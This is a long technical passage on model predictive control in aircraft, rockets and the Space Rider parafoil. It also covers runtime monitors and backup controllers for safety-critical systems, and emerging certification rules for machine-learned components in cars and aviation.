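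An approximate answer may slightly violate a limit, so Ferranti gave the solver tighter limits than the real ones. If an elevator can move up to 17 degrees and the solver may exceed its limit by 0.2 degrees, the designer gives the solver a limit of 16.8 degrees. The command then stays within the real limit even when the solver stops early. The aircraft loses a little of its control range, but the designer can prove that the controller remains stable with approximate answers.

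### Gust loads and test flights

When an aircraft flies into a rising gust, the extra lift bends its wings upwards. A controller can reduce the bending by briefly raising the ailerons, which would let manufacturers build lighter wings. MPC suits this task because it can include limits on the wing loads and use advance warning of gusts. An aircraft flying at 240 metres per second gets half a second's notice from a laser sensor that measures the wind 120 metres ahead. Airliners such as the Boeing 787 already reduce gust loads with conventional control laws, so MPC has to improve on those.

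Much of the research on MPC for gust loads has been done only in simulation, though there were some early experiments on related problems. Slegers (2005) mentions a wind-tunnel test in which predictive control significantly increased the damping of vibrations in a tiltrotor, an aircraft whose rotors tilt forward for cruising.

*Flight Testing of Real-Time Model Predictive Flight Control for Unmanned Flexible Aircraft* reports that in September 2023 a 25-kilogram unmanned aircraft with flexible wings flew 60 manoeuvres under MPC. The engineers had designed 42 linear controllers for different speeds and bank angles, and the software blended their data during flight. Each plan covered 2.8 seconds in 70 steps. Choosing ten commands separately at every step would have required solving for 700 unknowns, so the engineers described each command's path with five smooth curves, which reduced the number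 to 50.

The aircraft held its bank angle to within 1 degree in steady flight, despite winds and gusts of 2 to 5 metres per second. During the sharpest change, a 60-degree step in bank angle, it briefly slipped sideways by 6.8 degrees. These flights did not test gust load alleviation, which the engineers planned to add later. The published results cover only MPC, so a conventional controller might have flown the same manoeuvres just as well.

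The evidence for this research flight fell far short of level A. The engineers limited the solver to five iterations because they had found that its answers were already good by then. All the software on the flight computer took up to 36 of the available 40 milliseconds. This evidence was enough for an experiment because a safety pilot on the ground could take over at any time.

### Jet engines

A jet engine's controller has to deliver thrust without overheating the turbine, spinning the shafts too fast or stalling the compressor. Conventional software calculates a separate fuel flow for each of these requirements and selects among them. For example, if the thrust controller requests 1.2 kilograms of fuel per second, the temperature controller allows 1.1 and the stall controller allows 1.05, the software chooses 1.05. Engineers can read and test this logic easily. The control software for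 an airliner's engines is usually level A.

This selection adjusts only the fuel. An engine also has movable vanes and bleed valves, and opening a bleed valve can move the compressor away from a stall. An MPC system could choose the valve position and fuel flow together, and might deliver more thrust in the same situation. Brunell and colleagues presented a nonlinear MPC design for an aircraft engine in 2002. Richter and colleagues later simulated MPC for a large commercial turbofan, updating one actuator at a time to reduce the computing load. These studies show how MPC could help, but they don't provide the evidence an authority would need to approve it.

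### Landing a rocket

Rocket engineers had a stronger reason to use an optimiser. In *Autonomous Precision Landing of Space Rockets* (2017), SpaceX engineer Blackmore explains that the Falcon 9's first stage must reach zero speed at exactly zero altitude. Large engines are hard to throttle down to a hover, and every second of hovering wastes fuel.

Suppose a rocket falls at 100 metres per second and its engine can slow it by 10 metres per second every second. It needs 500 metres to stop. If the engine starts at 480 metres, the rocket hits the ground at 20 metres per second. If it starts at 520 metres and keeps the same thrust, the rocket stops 20 metres up and begins to rise.

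The rocket must also move sideways to correct for the wind. Blackmore says at least 99% of landings should achieve an accuracy of 10 metres on a ship or 30 metres at Cape Canaveral. The computer has a fraction of a second to find a path. If it finds none, the rocket crashes, and a path that is far from optimal may use up the fuel.

**Making the problem convex.** Engineers had been able to solve the vertical problem since the 1960s, but the three-dimensional one was harder, partly because an engine has a minimum thrust. For example, an engine might be able to push in any direction at 40 to 100% of its full thrust. It could then push left at 40% or right at 40%, but it could not produce the average of the two, which is zero thrust. The set of permitted thrusts has a hole in the middle, so the problem is not convex.

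In 2007, Açıkmeşe and Ploen found a way around this for landing on Mars. They added an unknown Γ, the amount of thrust that the lander pays for in fuel, and used these constraints for the actual thrust T:

‖T‖ ≤ Γ and 0.4 ≤ Γ ≤ 1

Here ‖T‖ is the size of the thrust. The new set is convex, but it includes some impossible plans, such as T = 0 with Γ = 0.4, in which the lander burns fuel but produces no thrust. Açıkmeşe and Ploen proved that, under suitable conditions, the plan that uses the least fuel always has ‖T‖ = Γ. The engine can therefore carry out the solver's plan. They also rewrote the equations in terms of the logarithm of the lander's mass, to account for the fuel it burns. The result is a second-order cone program, a convex problem that can limit the lengths of vectors. Interior-point methods can solve such problems with a proven bound on the amount of computation.

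NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory turned this approach into software called G-FOLD and tested it on a small rocket built by Masten Space Systems. Açıkmeşe (2024), in *Convex Optimization-based Trajectory Planning and Control*, dates the tests to 2013 and describes them as the first demonstration of real-time convex optimisation for a precise planetary landing. A failed test could have destroyed the rocket, but nobody was on board.

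SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015. Air resistance matters far more on Earth than on Mars, whose atmosphere is about 100 times thinner, so the company could not simply reuse the Mars method. Blackmore writes that SpaceX uses CVXGEN, a tool by Mattingley and Boyd, to generate customised flight code for fast onboard optimisation. CVXGEN produces C code for small problems that reduce to quadratic programs. It does not handle the cone constraints of the Mars method, so SpaceX probably uses an approximation or a different formulation.

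SpaceX has not published the formulation, and Blackmore doesn't describe how often the rocket re-solves the problem during a landing. The booster is a clear example of a solver in a critical function, but outsiders cannot tell how closely its guidance matches the MPC used in plants and cars.

SpaceX has since landed boosters hundreds of times. Even 500 landings in a row without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 0.6% of landings fail. That would be an excellent record for a rocket but far too weak to support the safety target for an airliner. SpaceX has also lost some boosters, although a loss need not involve the solver. In December 2018, for example, a pump for the steering fins stalled.

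Sprague (2024) reports in *Onboard decision-making record* that researchers at the University of Washington and NASA cut the time landing software takes to make an onboard decision to less than one second, meeting NASA's requirement.

### What a launch licence covers

The FAA licenses commercial launches in the United States to protect people and property not involved in the flight. A Falcon 9 booster does not need the kind of approval that an airliner does. Under rules that took effect in 2021, the expected number of public casualties must not exceed one per 10,000 launches, and the risk to any individual must not exceed one in a million.

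A company can meet these limits by keeping people away from the landing area. Suppose one landing in 100 fails, and each failure then causes an average of only 0.001 casualties. Landing adds 0.00001 expected casualties per launch, a tenth of the limit. The solver could be quite unreliable without putting the public at much risk.

The licence requires the company to identify the computer functions that matter for public safety and develop them with a rigour that fits the risk. But other protections can reduce how much safety depends on the landing solver. A Falcon 9 booster returning to Cape Canaveral stays on course for the sea until late in its descent, and the one with the stalled pump came down in the water near the coast. Boosters also land after the upper stage has separated, so the landing does not endanger any astronauts on board.

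### The Space Rider parafoil

The European Space Agency (ESA) is developing Space Rider, an uncrewed reusable spacecraft that returns from orbit and glides to its landing site under a parafoil, a steerable wing-shaped parachute. In the last few seconds, two winches pull the parafoil's control lines to slow the descent, a manoeuvre called the flare. The spacecraft must land with a vertical speed below 3.5 metres per second.

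The usual method reads the height at which to start the flare from a table, then pulls the lines without further corrections. Ramírez, Hewing and colleagues (2023), in *Embedded Optimization for Space Rider Re-entry Module Parafoil GNC*, replaced this with MPC. They worked at the Spanish company SENER, which designs the vehicle's guidance software, and at ESA. They built the controller in several steps:

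1. They simulated hundreds of landings with different masses and aerodynamic properties but no wind, using the table to control the flare.
2. They fitted a simple linear model that predicts the vertical speed from the winch position.
3. They used this model in an MPC controller that solves a QP 2.5 times a second.
4. They repeated the simulations with MPC in control and fitted the model again.

The controller has to minimise the speed at touchdown, but the time of touchdown depends on the speed. Solving for both together would make the problem nonlinear, so Ramírez and colleagues use the previous plan to predict the touchdown time, then minimise the speed at that time. The prediction becomes more accurate as touchdown nears. They also restrict the winch speed more tightly in the later steps of each plan, so that the controller keeps capacity in reserve for changes in the wind.

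SENER wrote its own interior-point solver to keep full control of the software. In tests on a small commercial computer board, the solver always needed fewer than ten iterations, and the program ran in under 7.5 milliseconds. The engineers still had to repeat these tests on the processor intended for the spacecraft.

In 1,000 simulated MPC landings with realistic wind, the average vertical speed was 2.02 metres per second. At least 99% of landings met the limit, with a margin of almost 0.4 metres per second, while the table-based method exceeded it by more than 1 metre per second. Two MPC landings were too fast, though the solver had not malfunctioned. Ramírez and colleagues traced both to unusual wind patterns, for which the winches were too slow. The project agreed to use faster winches, which removed the failures in simulation.

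The MPC flare was supposed to fly in 2023 on a smaller test vehicle, which Cardín (2023) describes as a cheaper and less risky way to try the landing software before dropping heavier models. But Ferrer's slides, *Space Rider Parafoil* (2024), still listed the small-scale flights among the next steps in October 2024. According to the same slides, most of the test flights use C code generated automatically from the design, but programmers write the final flight code by hand from a specification. Successful tests are therefore stronger evidence for the algorithm than for the code that will fly in space. To link that code to the algorithm, the engineers test it with reference data produced from the design.

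ESA's *Closing the loop* (2025) reports three successful autonomous drops of a weighted pallet. The pallet landed at 2 metres per second, close to the average in the MPC simulations. However, ESA does not identify the flare method, so the landing speed is not clear evidence for MPC.

The next stage was to drop a full-scale model. An anomaly cut short an attempt in May 2026 (Parsonson, 2026, *Space Rider test model lost following failed drop test*). On 6 October, a helicopter released the model about 3 kilometres above Sardinia. The first parachute worked, but the parafoil came off while opening and the model was lost, according to *ESA Provides New Details on Failed Space Rider Drop Test* (Parsonson, 2026). The flight ended long before the flare, so it provided no evidence for or against the landing controller.

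### Why airliners have been a harder case

None of the projects described here put online MPC into a critical function of a certified civil aircraft or engine. This doesn't prove that no such product exists, since manufacturers publish little about their control software. But Ferranti wrote in 2017 that the use of MPC in fast embedded systems was still limited and that aerospace engineers still relied heavily on methods such as PID.

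The lack of evidence about solvers is one explanation. It was a serious obstacle when Hartley and colleagues designed their 747 controller, and it remains one for problems of that size. It is less of an obstacle for small problems now, because engineers can prove limits on the solver's running time or use a table instead of a solver. If the solver were the only obstacle, small MPC functions should be fairly easy to certify.

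The quality of existing controllers probably matters more. Airbus has sold airliners with computerised flight controls since the 1980s, and their conventional software already keeps pilots from exceeding many limits. In normal flight, an airliner rarely needs the full range of its control surfaces, so MPC has few opportunities to do better. It helps most clearly near the limits or after a failure. Help after a failure is valuable but rarely needed, and it also requires correct information about the damage.

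Space Rider's engineers, by contrast, had a good reason to accept the extra work, because the table-based flare missed the landing requirement in their simulations even without wind. SpaceX needed to find a new path in a fraction of a second, and a failed landing would destroy a booster but kill no passengers.

Certification costs make a small gain even less attractive. A manufacturer with approved control software can reuse much of it in its next aircraft. For MPC it would have to produce new evidence for the solver, the model and the weights, and repeat some of that work after each change. A company will pay for this only if the new controller saves enough fuel or weight, or makes the aircraft noticeably safer. Manufacturers rarely publish these costs, so it is hard to say how much they matter compared with the small gain.

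## Backup controllers and runtime monitors

A company can also get a complex controller accepted by making sure that safety does not depend on it. Refineries did this when they ran MPC on ordinary computers above PID loops and independent shutdown systems. In a car or an aircraft, engineers can get a similar effect by adding a small backup controller, simple enough to check thoroughly, and a small runtime monitor that switches control to the backup when the main controller is leading the system into danger.

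### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) is mainly about upgrades. It describes a factory whose research department had found a way to improve yield and quality, but the line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control code had stopped the process and cost thousands of dollars.

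Many critical systems ran the same program on several computers and followed the majority, which made upgrades awkward. If engineers upgrade one of three computers, the other two outvote it and nothing improves. If they upgrade two and the new program has a bug, the system fails.

In Simplex, two controllers may give different commands as long as both meet the safety requirements. The new controller runs the plant while a trusted safety controller stands by. The new controller's commands pass through the safety program, which can block them. The safety program can also have priority on the processor, so that a new controller stuck in a loop cannot use up all the computing time.

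In a demonstration, Sha and colleagues used a personal computer to balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to change the control program while it ran, including by inserting any bugs they liked. According to the developers, the changes could improve the control but never make it worse.

Sha generalized the idea in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) describes the general form as switching between a high-assurance and a high-performance subsystem. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a slide summary of Sha's paper, Foo stresses that writing several different versions of a program can make a system less reliable, because each version gets a smaller share of the development effort, and that a simple, reliable core matters more.

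A program that sorts a list, for example, can use a fast, complicated routine and then check that the result contains the same items in the right order. If the check fails, the program sorts the original list again with a slow routine that someone has proved correct. The final list is right even if the fast routine has bugs. This method relies on being able to start again, which a car can't do once it has come too close to a wall.

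### When to hand over

The monitor therefore has to switch while the backup can still keep the system safe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that is currently within the system's limits. The safe set contains only those states from which the backup can keep the system within its limits from then on. A car heading for a wall 10 metres away at 20 metres per second is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because its brakes cannot stop it in time.

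Suppose the backup controller brakes at 8 m/s². From speed v, the car then stops within v²/(2 × 8) metres, so its state is safe if

distance to the wall ≥ v²/16

Suppose a car's main controller has failed and keeps the car at 20 metres per second, a speed at which it needs 25 metres to stop. A monitor checks the controller every 0.1 seconds. It predicts where each command would take the car by the next check and allows the command only if the car would still be in the safe set.

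| Distance now | Distance after another 0.1 s | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29.5 m | 27.5 m | 25 m | Allow the command |
| 27.5 m | 25.5 m | 25 m | Allow the command |
| 25.5 m | 23.5 m | 25 m | Brake now |

The car stops half a metre before the wall. A monitor that looked only at the current distance would have allowed one more step, and the car would have hit the wall at almost 5 metres per second.

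If the car is in the safe set, the monitor either allows a command that keeps it there or applies the brakes, which also keep it there. This safety argument works for any main controller, whether it is an MPC system, a neural network or a person. Hobbs and colleagues count this as a major advantage, because engineers can change the main controller without repeating the proof.

A real monitor needs a larger margin. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car travels another 4 metres. Allowing 1 metre for error in the distance sensor raises the threshold to 30 metres. On ice, where the car may brake at only 1.5 m/s², stopping alone takes 133 metres. Tabatabaeipour and Blanke, in *Calculation of Critical Fault Recovery Time for Nonlinear Systems*, treat the total time needed to detect, locate and recover from a fault as critical to safety. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller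 Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, say that existing methods for designing backup controllers set no deadline for correcting a dangerous course.

For most systems nobody can write the safe set as a formula this simple. The monitor can instead simulate the backup from the predicted next state and check that the manoeuvre breaks no limit and ends in a state where the system can safely remain, such as standing still. However, a long simulated manoeuvre is more sensitive to noise and errors in the model.

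### Johansen's architectures and his simulation

Johansen describes four ways to build MPC into a product, which differ in what surrounds the optimiser.

| Around the MPC system | What follows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The cheapest option, but the MPC system itself must be shown to be safe |
| A basic controller, such as PID loops | The basic controller can take over, but something has to decide whether to trust the MPC commands |
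| An independent safety system | Suits processes in which PID loops would limit performance, but a shutdown can cost hours or days of production |
| Both | The closest to a refinery |

He then proposes a more flexible design, in which several controllers compute commands and a separate program chooses among them. The candidates might be the new MPC plan, the rest of the previous plan, a second solver's answer and a PID controller's command. The program simulates each candidate faster than real time and ranks the results, first by whether they break any constraints and then by their cost.

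Johansen tested a simple version on a simulated aircraft that is unstable without constant control. MPC set the elevator and the flaperons (combined flaps and ailerons) to control the aircraft's pitch and angle of attack, planning half a second ahead. The backup was a linear controller from earlier research. The program kept using MPC if its predicted cost was below 20 or less than 1.1 times the backup's. These tolerances prevented noise from causing needless switches.

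In the first test, the MPC output froze from 2.5 to 4 seconds into the flight. For the first half second, the program still accepted the frozen command most of the time, because the aircraft was flying steadily and needed little correction. When the target changed at 3 seconds, the program quickly switched to the backup, and returned to MPC after the fault ended. Without the switch, the aircraft would have lost stability in less than a second.

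In the second test, Johansen added random errors with a standard deviation of 2 degrees to the MPC commands. The program switched to the backup immediately. Here the aircraft would have stayed stable without the backup but flown unsteadily.

These tests covered two artificial faults in one simulated aircraft. The program compared only cost-function values over the next half second, so unlike a Simplex monitor, it did not check whether the backup could still recover the aircraft. It also used the MPC system's own model and expected disturbances. Johansen chose this because an MPC plan is a fixed list of commands, and simulating it with a different model would exaggerate errors that the controller would correct at its next step. But a monitor that shares the controller's model may not detect that the model is wrong.

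### Where to spend the verification effort

Johansen argues that the quality of the backup should determine which program engineers check most carefully. If the backup is simple and performs almost as well as MPC, they should concentrate on checking the backup and the monitor, and can accept a fairly high fault rate in the MPC system. If falling back causes large losses or risks, they should spend more of their effort checking the MPC system.

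Suppose an MPC system fails once every 1,000 hours, and the backup always takes over safely. If each switch to the backup costs $100 in lost efficiency, halving the failure rate would save 5 cents an hour. If each switch shuts down a plant and costs $1 million, halving the failure rate would save $500 an hour. The MPC system is equally safe in both cases, but the company would gain much from a better solver only in the second.

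### Torque monitoring in car engines

The torque monitor in car engines guards against software faults in electronic throttles, which have no cable between the pedal and the engine. According to Großmann, Hirz and Fabian's *Efficient Application of Multi-Core Processors Within the 3-Level Monitoring Concept* (2016), the usual protection dates from the 1990s and is now standard for other car functions too.

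The monitoring concept is commonly called E-Gas. According to the blog post *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), Audi, BMW, Porsche, Volkswagen and Daimler compared their monitoring systems, found them almost identical and agreed on a standard version. Version 6.0 dates from 2015. E-Gas is a recommendation, as *Development and Comparison of Monitoring Functions for Electric Vehicles* (2013) points out, and carmakers use it alongside ISO 26262.

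The concept has three levels:

- Level 1 is the normal engine control software, which turns the driver's request into commands for the throttle, fuel and spark.
- Level 2 separately calculates the highest torque that the pedal position permits, estimates the torque the engine is producing, and cuts the power if the engine produces too much.
- Level 3 checks the computer. A separate chip regularly sends the processor test questions and can switch off the engine's actuators if an answer is wrong or late.

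Suppose the driver presses the pedal lightly and level 2 permits 80 newton metres. If the engine produces 130 for longer than a short tolerance time, level 2 reduces the power, whether the excess came from a wrong table entry or a solver that stopped too early.

An MPC engine controller belongs in level 1, so its developers do not have to prove that the solver can never request too much torque. They still have to make it reliable enough to sell, because drivers would not tolerate a car that often loses power. The same approach would not work for steering, where no direction is always safe.

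### Runtime assurance in aviation

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under 10 seconds. Auto GCAS, a system the US Air Force had introduced in 2014, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use the case to explain runtime assurance, the aviation term for this kind of monitoring. The pilot was the main controller, and nobody can verify a pilot as thoroughly as a simple program.

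The standards organisation ASTM has written a standard for such systems, F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. The second, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is still mainly for unmanned aircraft but may also apply to parts of manned ones. ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active.

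The standard covers "complex functions", meaning any software or hardware developed outside accepted aviation practices such as DO-178C. Machine learning is one of the standard's examples, and an MPC system with a commercial solver would also qualify. Four trusted components surround the complex function. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor looks for dangerous behaviour, a recovery function provides safe commands, and a switch selects which commands to use.

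Designers have to set a trigger threshold inside the limits that the aircraft must never exceed. If the aircraft must not bank beyond 60 degrees, for example, the monitor might act at 45. The gap must allow for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. Designers should also prevent rapid switching between the complex function and the recovery function.

Engineers must also work out where the protection applies. Suppose the monitor works at any height above 50 metres, but they have verified the recovery manoeuvre only between 100 and 3,000 metres. The protection then applies only within that range, and the operator may not use the system outside it.

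A safety assessment of the aircraft determines how rigorously engineers must develop the four trusted components. If the monitor and the recovery function are all that prevents a catastrophic failure, they could need level A evidence under DO-178C. But that evidence would cover a few small programs instead of a solver with hundreds of unknowns. Developers could then improve the complex function after certification with much less new paperwork.

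Following the standard does not guarantee approval. ASTM acknowledged in the 2021 edition that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions.

### Filters that change a command as little as possible

A Simplex monitor either allows a command or replaces it completely. This can make a car brake abruptly, wear out its actuators or switch back and forth between the main and backup controllers. A safety filter instead searches for the safe command closest to the one requested.

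In a predictive safety filter, MPC does this job. Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger at ETH Zurich developed the method from 2018, mainly for learned controllers. At each step the filter solves a problem of this form:

minimise (u₀ − u_requested)²

subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), every state and command within its limits, and x_N in a known safe set.

Only the first command, u₀, appears in the cost function. The rest of the plan serves to prove that the system can still reach a safe state. In the car example, the plan could end with the car stopped before the wall.

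Hobbs and colleagues describe a different type of filter that needs no long prediction. It uses a function h that is zero at the edge of the safe set and positive inside, and it limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −α · h

For the car, h can be 16d − v², where d is the distance. With α = 1 per second, the filter must brake at 8 − h/(2v) m/s² or harder whenever this value is positive. The table compares all three methods for a car whose main controller is set to hold 20 m/s.

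| Distance to the wall | Simplex | Predictive filter | Filter using h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 35 m | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| 25.5 m | 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 7.8 m/s² |
| 25 m | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |

The filter using h brakes gradually but interferes early. The predictive filter waits as long as Simplex does and then brakes a little less, but this uses up nearly all of the half-metre margin, so a real design would use a larger one.

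A predictive filter is easier to approve than an ordinary MPC system, even though it also has to solve an optimisation problem before each deadline, a difficulty the monitor was meant to avoid. If the solver fails, the system can follow the rest of the last accepted plan, which still leads to a safe state. Hobbs and colleagues point out that an untrusted program may propose such plans, as long as a trusted program checks each one before the system relies on it. The trusted program only has to simulate the plan and compare the result with the limits.

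### Systems that cannot simply stop

A car can usually brake to a stop, but an aircraft at altitude has to keep flying. For vehicles that cannot stop, Hobbs and colleagues suggest safe patterns of movement, such as a circle for an aircraft or an orbit for a spacecraft. The backup then needs working sensors, actuators and power for as long as the aircraft stays in the air.

Stopping can be dangerous for a car too, for example in the fast lane of a motorway. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (Lodder, van der Ploeg and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses nonlinear MPC as the backup. When the power steering fails in the paper's simulations, a diagnosis program passes information about the fault to the MPC model, and the controller then brings the car to a safe state among the surrounding traffic. This may be safer than braking in the lane, but the backup is a complex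 program whose solver needs its own safety evidence.

### False alarms

A monitor that intervenes too often may be worse than no monitor. Suppose a pilot gets into real danger once in 10,000 flight hours and the monitor raises a false alarm once in 100 hours. The pilot would get 100 false alarms for every real danger. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot predicted that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

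The developers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers decided from the results that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained for a successful recovery, by which point an attentive pilot would have pulled up.

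In the braking example, a driver who brakes gently at 4 m/s² starts 50 metres before the wall, so a monitor with a 30-metre threshold would not interfere. A monitor always set for ice would intervene more than 130 metres away and disrupt ordinary driving on dry roads. The monitor needs a reliable estimate of the road's grip to avoid both this disruption and intervening too late on ice.

### Wrong data and the proof of the monitor

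If the distance sensor shows 40 metres when the wall is 20 metres away, the main controller and the monitor will both classify the car as safe. A simple backup does not help, because the monitor never activates it. ASTM's input manager has to check whether readings are consistent, which would expose a stuck sensor, because the distance should fall as the car approaches the wall. A sensor that always adds 20 metres would pass this check, and only an independent measurement could expose the error.

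This limits what a monitor can do for learned components. If a neural network controls the brakes and a radar measures the distance, the monitor can check the network's commands against the radar. But if the network's task is to find obstacles in camera images, a monitor that relies on the same network cannot detect an obstacle the network missed.

Designers who check inputs must also decide what to do when a check fails. If a system it depends on has failed, Auto GCAS does not start a recovery and the pilot flies without its protection, because a faulty navigation unit might make it pull the aircraft into the ground.

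The monitor and the backup need strong evidence that they work. Suppose the main controller gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor or the backup fails on one such occasion in 10,000. Accidents would happen about once in 10 million hours. To reduce that to once in a billion hours, the monitor and backup together could fail only once in a million occasions. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three million trials without a failure. Engineers would therefore need a proof, which is realistic for the braking rule but much harder for an aircraft with many possible faults.

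Multiplying the two rates also assumes that the failures are independent. An icy road can make the main controller err and lengthen the braking distance at the same time. A better main controller reduces how often safety depends on the backup, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that some confidence in the main controller is still needed even with runtime assurance.

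## New rules for learned components, 2018 to 2026

An assessor of conventional aircraft software can ask which requirement any line of code serves. That question makes little sense for a neural network, because the program that runs it is short and does the same thing for every task. It multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and repeats this through several layers. A network that finds runways and one that finds pedestrians may differ only in their weights.

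An MPC solver's code is just as general, but an assessor can find an airliner's load limit in the data the solver reads, whereas nobody can point to the weights that make a network recognise a child.

The requirement is also incomplete. "Detect pedestrians" doesn't mention people in wheelchairs or people half hidden behind a van, and no engineer could list every such case. The training examples have to supply the missing cases. If they contain no wheelchair users, the network may never learn to detect them, and engineers won't find the gap by reading the requirement.

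Code coverage doesn't help either, because every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, described the shortcomings of existing standards in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), and then began to write a new one.

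### Cars and general industry

In December 2024, ISO published its first document for carmakers on learned components, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement than a full standard, so ISO can publish it sooner.

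The document extends both car standards from the earlier section. A programming error or a broken memory cell in the computer that runs a network is a malfunction, as in ISO 26262. A network that runs exactly as trained but misses a pedestrian in a dark coat has what ISO calls an output insufficiency, similar to the functional insufficiencies in ISO 21448. Developers must address both kinds of error before arguing that the car is safe.

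They derive requirements for the network, with metrics and thresholds, from a safety goal for the whole car. Suppose a network gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and the car brakes when the score passes a threshold.

| Threshold | Pedestrians missed, out of 1,000 | False alarms in 10,000 empty images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 15 |

A camera that takes 10 images a second takes 36,000 an hour. At that rate, the lower threshold would make the car brake needlessly 54 times an hour on an empty road instead of 7, even though it looks safer. Developers would probably need to require confirmation from a second sensor, or agreement among several images, before the car brakes.

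The ISO document describes properties that developers can use to build a safety argument, but it does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. The developer therefore still has to justify why a given miss rate is low enough. ISO's catalogue has listed the document as due for revision since February 2026.

ISO and IEC had already published a more general document, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in January 2024. It covers AI and functional safety in any industry and classifies uses of AI by their effect on the safety function. A network may perform the safety function, or engineers may use it only to develop that function. A network outside the safety function may still affect it, as a refinery's MPC system can affect how often the shutdown system acts.

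The report also sorts AI technologies into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which developers can identify. For Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. The small network that imitates the tank controller would probably belong in Class I, because an engineer can check its answers against the equation for the best command. A pedestrian detector would be in Class II at best.

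TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements for a company to meet. ISO and IEC are developing a follow-on, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

### EASA's process: operating domain and data

EASA set up a task force on AI in 2018 and has since published concept papers on the evidence it expects from applicants. The second issue, from 2024, covers AI that assists people (level 1) or works together with them (level 2). EASA (2026) opened a draft third issue for comments until 12 August. The draft adds level 3 (advanced automation), in which the human user may be remote or absent.

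Aviation engineers often draw development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. In 2020, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean added a second V for data and training, making it a W. A company might follow this process to develop a neural network that uses camera images to mark the runway on a pilot's display.

The company first defines the operational design domain, the conditions in which the network must work. It might choose daylight, at least 5 kilometres of visibility, no snow, and paved runways between 0.5 and 5 kilometres away. The company could divide this domain into five bands of distance, four positions of the sun, three bands of visibility, three runway surfaces, and wet or dry weather. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 360 combinations. At 100 images per combination, it needs 36,000, and including dirty lenses would double the number.

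The data need their own requirements for completeness, accuracy and correct labels. If 1% of the test images were mislabelled, a perfect network would appear to have a 1% error rate, so the test could not show that it met a required error rate of 0.5%.

The company must also keep its training and test data separate. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart on the same approach are nearly identical, so if one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the network can score well by memorizing the training images. A better test uses airports that don't appear in the training data.

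### Learning assurance and verification

EASA uses the term learning assurance for the planned work of showing that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the objectives, which require the company to document how it produced each version of the network, from raw data to the final training run. If the company wants credit for the training software, it must also qualify that software as a tool. The preferred approach is to rely on the software as little as possible and gather evidence about the finished network, whose weights no longer change.

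One objective asks for a quantified limit on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs. Learning theory offers a simple bound. With 95% confidence, the error rate on new inputs exceeds the measured rate by at most

√[(ln M + ln 20) / (2n)]

Here n is the number of independent examples, and M is the number of different networks that training could have produced. If each weight can take one of 256 values, a network with 10 weights has M = 256¹⁰ = 2⁸⁰.

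| Network and data | M | n | Largest gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank network with 10 weights, training data | 2⁸⁰ | 10,000 | 5.4 |
| Runway network with 1 million weights, training data | 2^8,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 167 |
| Either network, fresh test data | 1 | 10,000 | 1.2 |

A gap of 167 percentage points is uninformative, since no error rate can exceed 100%. The fresh test data give a far better result because they played no part in choosing the network, so they test only one network. Researchers have sharper bounds, but large networks remain difficult. EASA managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find practical ways of meeting such objectives. Its partners were Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis.

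Even the third row holds only if the images in service come from the same mix of conditions as the test images. A low error rate per image can also still mean frequent errors. A network that is wrong on 0.2% of its images, at 10 images a second, makes 72 errors an hour. Averaging over several images is of limited help, because a shadow that looks like a runway will still be there in the next image.

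The company then tests how the network responds to noise, small changes in the image and conditions near the edge of its domain. It also has to show that the network still works on the aircraft's computer. Engineers usually train the network on large machines with precise arithmetic, and they may round its weights to fit a smaller chip. If rounding lowers the network's score for a runway from 0.503 to 0.498, and the threshold is 0.5, the runway disappears from the display. If the company later changes the computer, it must analyze which evidence is still valid.

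### Explanations and monitoring

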